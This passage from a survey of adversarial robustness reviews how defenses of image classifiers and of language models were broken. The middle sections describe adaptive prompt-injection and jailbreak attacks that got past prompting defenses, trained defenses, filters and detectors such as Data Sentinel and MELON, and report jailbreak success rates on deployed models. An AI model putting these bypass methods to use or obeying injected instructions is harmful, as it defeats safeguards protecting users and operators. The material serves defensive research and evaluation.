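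Gradient masking is a fairly good explanation of why these defenses looked robust. It predicts which defenses will fail and how, and when researchers remove the part that masks the gradient, the attack starts to work, as it should if masking was what blocked it. But gradient masking does not explain why the underlying network misclassifies slightly altered pictures, so someone could understand every one of these breaks and still know very little about that original failure.

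### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A standard test might catch recurring errors. Croce and Hein combined four attacks into one procedure, AutoAttack, that needs no tuning. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their step size automatically. They start with large steps and halve them when progress slows, then continue from the best point found so far. The third attack looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients, so masking them does not stop it.

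One version of projected gradient descent uses the ordinary loss. The other uses a variant of a loss designed to be immune to the multiplication by 1,000 described above. If $z_y$ is the score of the correct class and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores, the loss is

$$L = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}} .$$

If the correct class scores 9 and the next two score 5 and 1, it equals −4/8 = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 does not change it. It becomes positive when a wrong class has the highest score.

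Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than reported for all but two models, and for 13 it was lower by more than 10 points. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses, not as the strongest possible attack. It calculates new changes to the images for each model, but it is not adaptive because its procedure is fixed in advance. Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because none of their own strategies would have beaten all thirteen defenses they studied.

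In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) present a public leaderboard that excludes models whose gradients are zero, models that behave randomly and models that run an optimisation on each input. They reasoned that these features often make attacks harder without making the model more robust, and that no standard test for them is reliable, though they accept that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard against some good defenses. They run AutoAttack on the models they admit, flag results that look unreliable and invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. The leaderboard ranks each model by the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced.

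RobustBench listed the best robust accuracy on CIFAR10 at 8/255 as 73.71% in April 2026. The network dates from 2024, and its creators trained it with 300 million synthetic images, although CIFAR10 itself has only 60,000. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranked it first in June. The best figure in March 2021 was 66.56%, and the entry for Mądry and colleagues' original method is 44.04%, close to the 45.8% they measured themselves. Defenses have improved, and no attack reported to the leaderboard has lowered the top figure. But the leading network labels 93.68% of unaltered photographs correctly, so attackers can still make it fail on about a fifth of the photographs it would otherwise get right.

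Some entries below the top were less robust than first measured. MeanSparse is added to already trained networks to filter out small variations in their internal features. *MeanSparse* (2024) reports that a significant gain in robustness remained under an adaptive attack. The best version scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, enough for first place. An attack with an approximated backward pass then lowered its score to 73.10%, slightly below the 73.71% of the same network without MeanSparse. A second MeanSparse entry fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, below the 71.07% of the network it was built on.

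The same thing happened to one of the nine defenses from 2022, which adds a layer based on differential equations. Its leaderboard score fell from 71.28% to 64.20%, below the 66.56% of its underlying network. Croce, Gowal and colleagues had worked out why an earlier test of this defense went wrong. The defense's creators had also used AutoAttack to alter pictures to fool the underlying network, then tried those pictures on the defense. AutoAttack returns the original picture when it finds no successful change, so most of the pictures they tried were unaltered.

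The excluded defenses have had larger corrections. DiffPure, a diffusion purifier, was reported to have 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR10. Other researchers later estimated about 46.84% by computing full gradients and averaging over the randomness, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). *TARO* (2026), which proposes a rival purifier, re-examined two versions of a defense called CLIPure. Both versions clean the image by following gradients that they compute, so an attacker must calculate how those gradients change with the input. The original evaluation left out part of this calculation. With it included, robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from 91.1% and 88.0% to 0.0% for both.

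Some defenses may have held up. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defenses that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One of them masked gradients, as earlier defenses had, and adaptive attacks broke it. Versions that reconstruct more realistic images lost only a little accuracy under attack. Attacks using the true gradient were the most effective or nearly so, as expected when the gradient is usable. At a perturbation size of 16/255 this was no longer always true, and testing by one team cannot rule out that another will find a better attack.

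### What the counts prove

The four re-evaluations cover 41 defenses, and the claims for only two fully held up. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes a persistent cycle in which people propose defenses and adaptive attacks break them. Zhang and colleagues write that all empirical defenses of this type end up broken, except those based on adversarial training.

Nobody has tested enough defenses to know how often they were broken. To build *AutoAdvExBench*, a benchmark for AI agents, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) searched 612,495 papers from ten years and used a simple text classifier to pick out just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples. A language model narrowed these to 1,652 possible defense papers, with a fairly high rate of false positives. The team then looked for papers that linked to code and checked them by hand, which left 211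 that were certainly defenses and differed enough from one another. They got the code for 46 of these to run.

They also count over thirty published defenses that later work has shown to be ineffective, about 2% of the 1,652. Most of the rest have never faced an independent adaptive attack, so this fraction can't be used to estimate how many would survive one. It does show how little of the field the famous re-evaluations cover.

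The sample is also not random. Attackers may prefer defenses that look weak, and a failed attack makes a less attractive paper. Tramèr and colleagues avoided the second problem by publishing every result, and the selection rule at ICLR 2018 left little room for choice. But all of their targets had passed peer review at leading conferences, so they might be better than average. Even if thirteen defenses were drawn at random and all were broken, that would be weak evidence about the whole field. If a fifth of all defenses were sound, the chance of drawing none of them would be $0.8^{13}$, or about 5%.

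The break rate also depends on whether one counts papers or distinct ideas. The census found dozens of variants of adversarial training, which differ in how they train the network but look much alike to an attacker. Carlini, Rando and colleagues kept only one or a few of them. If most of the variants are sound, the break rate is lower among all defense papers than among distinct ideas. The re-evaluations mostly sampled distinct ideas, and the evidence about those is much stronger. It is a reason to expect little from a new defense that does not use adversarial training, especially one that relies on randomness, rounding or a long computation at test time.

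More attacks on the remaining defenses would improve the estimate, but getting the code to run is difficult. In the census, 165 of the 211 defenses still did not run after a few hours of work on each, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions. The census stresses that this does not make the papers wrong. When Athalye and colleagues tested nine defenses in 2018, they spent five times as long rebuilding them as attacking them.

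## How often defenses of language models were broken

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-evaluated twelve recent defenses of language models, as earlier teams had done for image classifiers. The creators of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks, which are tailored to each defense, broke all twelve and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

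The defenses' creators had mostly used either static tests, which reuse attacks that once worked on other models, or a general-purpose attack algorithm that they had not adapted to their defense. Nasr and colleagues consider this testing worse than that done in image research a decade earlier.

### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

The defenses work in four ways:

- Prompting defenses add text to what the model reads. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a passage that an algorithm has optimised to stop jailbreaks.
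- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model itself on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters. These are separate models that read text on its way into or out of the main model and block whatever they classify as an attack.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know, such as a secret word, to detect that untrusted text has taken control of the model.

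Nasr and colleagues tested two defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks and the other ten defenses against prompt injections. All their attackers repeated a cycle of proposing an input, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and revising them. Gradient-based attacks are still unreliable on text, so they used one only against RPO and otherwise relied on three other kinds of attacker.

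In the reinforcement learning attack, a language model writes an attack, receives the defended model's response and a score, and tries again. Each session has five rounds, and the attacking model goes through 32 sessions per example. Training adjusts its parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Nasr and colleagues also gave the attacking model the method section of the paper that introduced the defense.

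The search attack imitates evolution. A language model rewrites promising earlier attempts, eight at a time, and another model scores each attempt from 1 to 10 by how close it came to success. The search uses at most 800 queries to the defended system.

The remaining attackers were more than 500 people who entered an online competition with $20,000 in prizes. They submitted one attempt at a time and could see the model's reasoning and actions, but nobody told them that a defense might be in place.

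### Static and adaptive results

Most of the prompt injection tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model with email, a calendar and similar tools carries out a user's task, while something it reads contains an attacker's instruction. These are the attack success rates that Nasr and colleagues give for four of the defenses:

| Defense | Kind | Static test | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
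| Spotlighting | prompting | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | prompting | as low as 1% | over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | training | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | filter | 0% | 71% |

PIGuard was the most resistant filter, and the other three let through about 90% of attacks or more. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ.

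The static attack's success rate depends heavily on the model behind the defense. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it succeeded in 30% of cases with no defense, 28% with Spotlighting and 21% with Prompt Sandwiching, so even a static test on that model would have shown how little these defenses helped. Against GPT-5 Mini, it never succeeded, with or without a defense. Even a useless defense would therefore have scored perfectly in a static test on GPT-5 Mini, although the search attack succeeded against the undefended model in 75% of cases.

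The search attack and the competition's human participants targeted the same 29 combinations of task, model and defense. The search succeeded on 69% of them, and the participants collectively succeeded on all 29. This comparison favours the humans, because up to several hundred people worked on each combination while the search ran once. The best individual succeeded on 75%, and the other two people who tried all 29 did worse than the search.

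Most individual attempts failed, however. On one task with a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, people succeeded in 11.1% of attempts without a defense and in 0.4% with the MELON defense. Attackers still eventually got past MELON.

### Why each kind of defense failed

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching emphasise the user's task, on the assumption that an injection works by distracting the model from it. Successful attacks often presented the malicious action as a necessary part of the task, and emphasising the task does nothing against such attacks. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with and without prompting defenses.

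The defenses that train the model failed because new attacks did not resemble the ones in the training data. The reinforcement learning attack mostly got past them by imitating instructions from the system's operator. Nasr and colleagues point out that training image classifiers on a fixed set of attacks had also failed, and that only adversarial training with fresh attacks gave meaningful robustness.

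Filters have to recognise an attack from its text, but many successful injections looked like ordinary office instructions. Only someone who knew what the user wanted could tell that they were malicious. A filter strict enough to block them would also block a lot of legitimate text. Existing filters already interfere with normal work. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, completed 74% of AgentDojo's user tasks without a defense and 39% with PIGuard.

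Data Sentinel gives a detector model the suspicious text and asks it to ignore that text and repeat a secret word. If the detector fails to repeat the word, the text has probably taken control of it. One attack beat this defense by redefining the user's task to include the attacker's, so the detector did not flag the text. The main model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defense.

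MELON runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless request for a summary. If the model takes the same action both times, the action must have come from the untrusted text, not the user. MELON misses injected instructions that take effect only in the first run. The search attack found some of these by chance, and it succeeded 76% of the time against MELON on Llama 3.3 70B without knowing how the defense worked. With full knowledge of the method and code, it succeeded 95% of the time.

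Each of these defenses depends on a sign that usually accompanies attacks, such as a resemblance to earlier attacks or a failure to repeat a word, and an attacker can avoid that sign. This explains fairly well why the defenses failed, but not why the underlying model obeys text that it should treat as data. The search attack provided no obvious new clues either, since Nasr and colleagues noticed no strategy in its output that was completely new to the literature or the internet.

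### Limits of the twelve re-evaluations

The twelve defenses, like the image defenses, are not a random sample. Nasr and colleagues chose the twelve to cover a wide range of techniques. They followed each defense's own test procedure where they could, and warn against comparing the success rates of defenses tested on different benchmarks.

The attackers had generous resources, since the aim was to test whether a defense could be beaten, not how hard it was to beat. The search attack even received the filters' confidence scores, whereas a criminal who hides an instruction in a web page may never find out what the victim's assistant did with it.

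The reinforcement learning attack sometimes got a high score without succeeding, for example by repeating a phrase until the model echoed it. Nasr and colleagues checked all the attacks by hand to rule this out.

Some defenses also did better than the headline result suggests. Nasr and colleagues write that prompting defenses made models no more robust, but Spotlighting cut the search attack's success rate on GPT-5 Mini to 47%, from 75% with no defense. With PIGuard, the rate was 49%. They expect that an attacker with a larger budget could beat GPT-5 Mini too. That is plausible because the search's results varied a lot between runs, but they did not test it.

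### The case for raising the attacker's cost

Defenders can object that this is the wrong standard. Real attackers have limited time and skill, and every failed attempt gives the operator a chance to notice them. A defense that doubles the work of an attack will make some of them give up. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, calling filters useful against unsophisticated attacks.

The argument depends on how much a defense increases the attacker's effort, which researchers can measure. Successful search attacks on undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 13 queries. The median was 14 with either Spotlighting or Prompt Sandwiching and 46 with PIGuard. Even 33 extra queries would be little additional work for an attacker with an automated tool.

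According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, when the requests related to biological weapons. The institute's staff found universal jailbreaks, single techniques that work across a range of harmful requests, in every system they tested. A 40-fold increase in effort would stop many people, even if it would not stop a determined group.

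If one expert spends weeks finding a universal jailbreak and then posts it online, everyone else can use it without repeating that work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed a rating scheme that accounts for such differences in effort, similar to the severity scores that security researchers give to software flaws. The scheme rates a jailbreak by what an attacker gains from it, how much it covers and how little effort it takes to use (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*).

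### Tests of deployed models

Academic defenses often have a single component, while companies can combine several and repair them when someone finds a weakness. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, compared companies' defenses in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 67 attack techniques, mostly from papers, code repositories and online forums, and wrote their own versions. They randomly combined these into 1,000 jailbreaks, and an experienced tester put together another 500 by hand.

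They tried the jailbreaks on requests for help in five areas: cyberattacks, chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological or nuclear weapons, and explosive weapons. To save money, they first ran each jailbreak on a few requests and kept only those that worked at least half the time. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it then succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in one area.

None of the 1,500 jailbreaks worked on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, 63 of the random jailbreaks and 385 of the handmade ones worked. On Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 random and 231 handmade ones did. Timm and colleagues estimate that an attacker with their tools could find a universal jailbreak by random search for about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini. For Fable 5 and Sol, FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a likely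 minimum cost of more than $14,000.

For the handmade jailbreaks, the tester chose combinations of tricks that tended to work in practice, and 77% of them were universal on Grok, compared with 6% of the random ones. So a long record of attack tricks can help somebody predict which new combinations will work. But the handmade and random jailbreaks did best on mostly the same pairs of model and area, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairs. Timm and colleagues conclude that experience improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already exposed, but did not uncover different ones.

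All these attacks were static, so the good results don't show how the models would hold up against attacks revised in response to the target. Timm and colleagues deliberately left out such methods because they take too many resources to run at this scale, and they admit that these methods can be especially effective against the most robust models. Finding no success in 1,000 random tries also does not rule out that some combinations work. If 3 in every 1,000 combinations worked, a sample of that size would still miss all of them about 5% of the time.

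The scoring was also more likely to miss a successful jailbreak than to count a failed one as a success. Timm and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if three automated ratings all agreed that it was. Measured against human judgments, this procedure counted 2.3% of failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on 80% of requests would score about 61% and would not count as universal.

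We learn much more from a static test when the model fails it than when it passes. In May 2026, *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model refused every harmful request made directly. But a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2, worked on every request without any changes, and needed about 15 minutes of effort.

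No adaptive attack was needed to show that this model's safeguards were weak. DeepSeek has also published the model's parameters, so anyone can keep a copy that the company cannot repair.

Newer models can still be broken, at rates that vary widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers a public competition in November 2026 in which 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, to 11.4% for the weakest. Skill matters a great deal, as only 1,179 of the participants broke any model, so the attempts were not independent. If they had been, an attacker would have had a 50% chance of breaking the strongest model within about 231 tries.

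### Layered classifiers

Anthropic and OpenAI both surround their models with several filters. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes this approach. One classifier reads the user's input and another reads the model's answer as it appears. The developers list harmful and acceptable kinds of content in a document they call a constitution, and use it to generate training examples. When a new threat appears, they can revise the constitution and generate more. They also train the classifiers on large amounts of harmless text to keep them from blocking too many ordinary requests.

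The output classifier stops many common universal jailbreaks because, however strange the prompt, the attacker still wants an answer that contains forbidden information, and the classifier can look for that information. The attacker might try to get the model to disguise its answer, and the input classifier is meant to catch such attempts. This job is probably easier than that of the filters Nasr and colleagues broke, which had to recognise a malicious instruction among ordinary office text.

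*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a newer version, in which the classifier reads each answer together with the conversation that led to it, which makes disguised answers easier to recognise. The system first runs checks that use little compute, then runs a more demanding classifier only on what they flag. It also uses probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal activations instead of its text. Anthropic's researchers consider this version's wrongful refusals rare enough and its computing needs low enough for everyday use.

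Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results in their test to more than a year of work on defensive layers. Anthropic deployed its classifiers in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed a multilayered defense in July 2025. That explanation is plausible, but their experiment does not establish it, because the companies also train their models differently and FAR.AI could only use the finished services. Separating the effect of the layers from that of training would require attacking the same model with the layers on and off.

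The UK AI Security Institute writes that people had spent over 3,700 hours attacking Anthropic's classifiers, with only one complete success. In 2026 the institute's researchers built an automated attack that beat these classifiers and the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5. They advised developers to look for suspicious patterns across conversations as well as within each one.

Such a result applies to one version of the system and doesn't establish how secure the product is a few months later. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, a tester who works with the leading developers describes finding attacks on Anthropic's classifiers and on OpenAI's GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, reporting them and helping to fix them. Such repairs give these products an advantage over a defense that exists only in a paper.

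### Limiting what a deceived model can do

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) start from a different assumption in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. They accept that an attacker may deceive the model and try to make sure that a deceived model cannot do much damage. Their system, CaMeL, separates the user's request from everything else the assistant reads:

1. A language model reads only the user's request and writes a plan for carrying it out, as a short program in a restricted version of the Python programming language.
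2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the plan. If a step requires understanding untrusted text, a second language model reads the text, but this model cannot use any tools.
3. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before every action, such as sending an email, it checks the origin of the data against a set of rules and blocks the action if the rules forbid it.

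Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Anna the notes from a meeting, and the notes contain an attacker's instruction to delete the user's files. The plan is made before any model reads the notes, and it contains no step that deletes files. The attacker might instead try to change the address the notes are sent to. If the address came from the notes, a rule against sending private material to addresses from untrusted sources would block the email.

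CaMeL's rules can be more precise than a general restriction on tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that has permission to send email. An injected instruction can use that permission to send out confidential data in a plausible message. CaMeL can allow one email and block another because it tracks where their contents came from.

Nasr and colleagues did not attack CaMeL or two similar designs, because most of the injections in their tests were guaranteed to fail against them, since the attacker's text arrives too late to change the plan. Unlike a low attack success rate, this guarantee does not depend on how clever or new the injection is, but it does depend on the rules and the interpreter. *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that several features of Python make it hard to prove where data can flow, and recommends a simpler language built for the purpose.

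The guarantee does not cover false statements in a document that an attacker controls, and the assistant may include them in a summary. The design also does not help against jailbreaks, because in a jailbreak the attacker writes the request from which the model makes its plan.

The main drawback is that the assistant becomes less useful, because some tasks don't allow it to decide on its actions in advance. If a user asks it to do whatever a colleague's latest email requires, the right plan depends on the email, but CaMeL removes that dependence. Nasr and colleagues say that such designs suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce what an assistant can do. They suggest testing them on tasks where the plan has to depend partly on untrusted text, since an injection might still work there.

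## Explaining adversarial examples by the data and by flaws in the model

The first explanation to win wide acceptance was that deep networks are too linear. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They started with a linear classifier, which adds up weighted colour values as the linear spam filter adds up weighted words. Suppose the attacker changes every value by the full budget $e$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. All the changes then push the total the same way, and it moves by

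$$e \cdot m \cdot n ,$$

where $m$ is the average size of a weight and $n$ is the number of values.

A CIFAR10 photograph has 3,072 colour values. With an average weight size of 0.1 and a budget of 8/255, the attack moves the total by 3,072 × 0.1 × 8/255, or about 9.6. If the attacker picks the directions at random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is $\sqrt{3072}$ × 0.1 × 8/255, or about 0.17, when all the weights have size 0.1. Knowing the signs of the weights makes the attack about 55 times as strong, and this advantage grows with the square root of the number of values.

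### What the linear account gets right and wrong

Designers build deep networks largely from linear parts because these are easier to train, though the networks as a whole are not linear. If the linear parts are why the networks fail, one step along the gradient's sign should often be enough to fool them. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, changing each pixel by at most 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a deep network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong.

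The account also explains why training on random noise protects a network much less than training on attacks. A network trained on digits with random changes of the same size as the attack still got 86.2% of the attacked digits wrong. Training on the attack itself reduced the error rate to 17.9%. Averaging the answers of twelve networks barely helped, as expected if they all shared the weakness.

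Goodfellow and colleagues also predicted that different networks would make the same mistakes, because each would resemble a linear classifier trained on the same data. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misread an attacked digit, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. When the deep network and a strongly nonlinear model, which responds only to inputs close to certain stored points, both misread a digit, they gave the same wrong answer 54.3% of the time. The nonlinear model still misread 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those answers was only 1.2%. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that their hypothesis did not explain all the mistakes that networks share.

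In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) called the linear explanation generally accepted but proposed a different one. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) tested the linear explanation's central assumption. Many networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they behave exactly linearly within small regions and change slope at the borders. Sotoudeh and Thakur wrote an algorithm that finds every border along the straight line from an image to its altered version. If the linear explanation is right, the two images should lie in the same region, or at least in regions with similar slopes.

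The line from the original image toward the adversarial example crossed many linear regions, usually more than a line of the same length in a random direction. Along it, the gradient differed from its value at the original image by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer regions along such lines, so the more robust networks were more linear.

This is a serious failure for an explanation based on linearity. It does not refute the arithmetic by which many tiny changes add up to a large one, since a network can be both very linear and hard to fool if its slopes are shallow. But this arithmetic doesn't explain the weights. Explaining why the network fails also requires explaining why training produces weights that make it react so strongly to patterns no person can see.

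### The argument from geometry

Some theorists blame the number of dimensions instead. In *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Mehalel study convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over an image. They prove that if such a network has random weights and gives yes-or-no answers, an attacker can usually reverse its answer to an image $x$ with a change whose length is of the order of

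$$\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{d}} ,$$

where $\|x\|$ is the length of the image as a vector and $d$ is the number of input values. For 3,072 values that is roughly 2% of the image's length, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network.

The idea of the proof is short. The sign of the network's output gives the answer. With high probability, the output is no larger than some number $a$, while its gradient has at least some length $C$ and changes by no more than $C/3$ within a distance of $2a/C$. Suppose the output is positive. An attacker who moves that far against the gradient lowers it by at least

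$$\frac{2a}{C} \cdot \frac{2C}{3} = \frac{4a}{3} ,$$

which is more than $a$, so the sign flips.

By Woodward's standard, this dependence on the number of inputs could be part of a causal explanation. But the theorem applies to untrained networks with a fixed number of layers and smooth activation functions. Adversarial training also makes a network much harder to fool without changing the number of inputs, so the number of inputs cannot be the whole cause.

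### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause of adversarial examples in the data. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, visible to people or not. If photographs contain non-robust features, a network will learn them. These features predict the label, but small changes to the image can disrupt them, so an attacker can exploit a network that relies on them.

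Their definitions make this precise for two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if, on average over the data, it agrees with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0 .$$

It is robust if it stays useful when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image:

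$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|d\| \le e} y \cdot f(x+d)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad \text{for some } \gamma > 0 .$$

A useful feature is non-robust if this average falls below zero, so that under attack the feature points to the wrong class.

Suppose one feature has a usefulness of 0.8 and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. It keeps 0.7, so it is robust. Another has a usefulness of 0.3, but the attacker can shift it by 0.5, which leaves −0.2, so it is not robust. If a feature is a weighted sum of colour values, the attacker can shift it by $e \cdot m \cdot n$, the same quantity as in the linear account. Ilyas and colleagues added the claim that it makes sense for the network to use non-robust features, because they help on unaltered images.

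### Training on images that all look mislabelled

To test this claim, they built a training set in which only non-robust features could teach a network the right answers:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR10.
2. Choose a wrong target class for each training image, either at random or by a fixed rule. (The random choice can occasionally pick the true class.)
3. Alter the image slightly, so that the classifier assigns it to the target class.
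4. Label the altered image with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images and labels.
6. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

For example, an attack with the target class "frog" alters a photograph of a dog, and the altered picture is labeled "frog". A person still sees a dog, so only the attack's changes match the label. If those changes reflected only a quirk of the first classifier, learning them would not help the new network recognize real photographs of frogs, and it would do no better than guessing, which gives 10% accuracy.

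The new network classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly when the targets were random and 43.7% when they followed a fixed rule. A network trained on the original data scored 95.3%. On a version of the ImageNet photograph collection with fewer classes, the new network scored 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with rule-based ones. Ilyas and colleagues inferred that the attack had altered patterns that also predict labels in ordinary photographs.

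The result with the fixed rule is more surprising. If the rule labels every dog a "frog", a network can fit the training set from the visible dog alone. Such a network would label ordinary dogs as frogs and score below chance. The trained network still reached 43.7%, so it had also learned the patterns people cannot see.

In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. They took an adversarially trained network and generated new images that produced nearly the same activity in its last hidden layer as the originals did. These images mostly contained the features that the robust network used. Another network, trained on them in the ordinary way, was fairly robust. Changing the data, while keeping the type of network and the training method the same, therefore changed how easily the network failed.

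The account also offers a reason why attacks transfer, since networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features.

### The exchange in Distill

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on these experiments, with replies from the original team. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), even the initially sceptical researchers could not refute the result, and instead replicated and extended it. Several of them, however, found limits to what it proves.

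Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the new network had learned from non-robust features alone. A visible feature might equal 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. With random targets, the images labelled "cat" are half cats and half dogs, so the feature averages 0 among them and doesn't help the network predict the label. But if the attack shifts each image's value by 0.1 towards its target, the average becomes 0.1, and the visible feature is now weakly correlated with the label.

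Goh measured this leakage by training a simple linear model on the altered CIFAR10 images, using only ten features that he had shown to be robust. With random targets, the model classified 23.5% of ordinary test images correctly. Goh concludes that the leakage accounts for at least 23.5 points of an 88% accuracy. But the 88% matches Ilyas and colleagues' result for the reduced ImageNet, and their result for CIFAR10 is 63.3%. Subtracting the 10% that guessing would give from both CIFAR10 figures leaves 13.5 of 53.3 points, so visible cues explain at least a quarter of what the network learned.

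With the fixed rule, the same model scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing. A slight shift cannot make a visible feature useful there, because every image labelled "frog" still shows a dog. Goh therefore found it plausible that non-robust features produced most of the accuracy in that version, so its headline accuracy, the lower of the two, is the better evidence.

Eric Wallace, another commenter, suggested that the new network might be copying the old one through its mistakes. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new network cannot be reproducing the old one's weights. It could be copying the old one's features, which was their own hypothesis. A network that copied only useless quirks would do badly on ordinary photographs.

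### Adversarial examples that are only bugs

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attacker can also fool a network without touching any useful feature. He trained ten further networks on the same task and changed what the attack tries to minimise. With $L(f, x, y)$ for the loss of network $f$ on image $x$ with label $y$, with $t$ for the target class and with $f_1, \dots, f_{10}$ for the extra networks, the attacker minimises

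$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y) .$$

The first term pushes the attacked network towards the wrong answer, while the second keeps the ten others answering correctly. If a pattern really predicts the target class, the other networks have probably learned it too, so the attack has to avoid it.

At a budget of 8/255, this attack fooled the chosen network 98.6% of the time, almost as often as ordinary projected gradient descent. But it fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the ordinary attack. Nakkiran then repeated the experiment with mislabelled images and a fixed rule. A network trained on images from the ordinary attack reached 23.7% accuracy on unaltered photographs, and one trained on images from his attack reached 2.5%. The second network had learned from the visible content and applied the false labels to it.

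He also built a case in which the data do not cause the failure at all. The task is to tell all-white images from all-black ones, with a little noise in the pixels and a wrong label on 10% of the images. A simple linear classifier can do this and withstand changes of up to 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A deep network trained until it fits nearly every training image, including the mislabelled ones, fails on almost all test images after a change of 0.01. If training stops after one pass through the data, the network is robust. It fails in this case because longer training makes it memorise the wrong labels.

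He also objected that the definition does not distinguish a vulnerable data set from a safe one. For any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one that gives the same values on all the real data and differs only on altered images, so every data set formally has non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definitions admit some artificial cases, but argue that the fixed-rule experiment rules these out. If the useful part of a feature were robust and only a useless part could be reversed, the new network would have attached the useful part to the wrong label and then failed on ordinary photographs. That seems right, so the experiment supports a stronger claim than the definition expresses, and a good definition is still missing.

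Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to say that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, or that the data set is their only cause. They meant that fixing the bugs would not remove the features. They thought Nakkiran's result supported their account, because the examples that did not transfer also taught a new network nothing useful.

### Changes that nobody made on purpose

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks thought the discussion was too narrow. Researchers who study distribution shift, the difference between training data and the data a model is later given, already accepted that models rely on superficial patterns and fail when these patterns change. Attacks are only one cause of such changes. Gilmer and Hendrycks cited networks that reach 50% accuracy on ImageNet from fine detail alone, in pictures that look plain grey to people. They also warned that adversarial training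 can reduce one weakness while worsening another, since it lowered accuracy on foggy images from 85.7% to 55.3%. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that robustness should cover far more than tiny changes to pixels.

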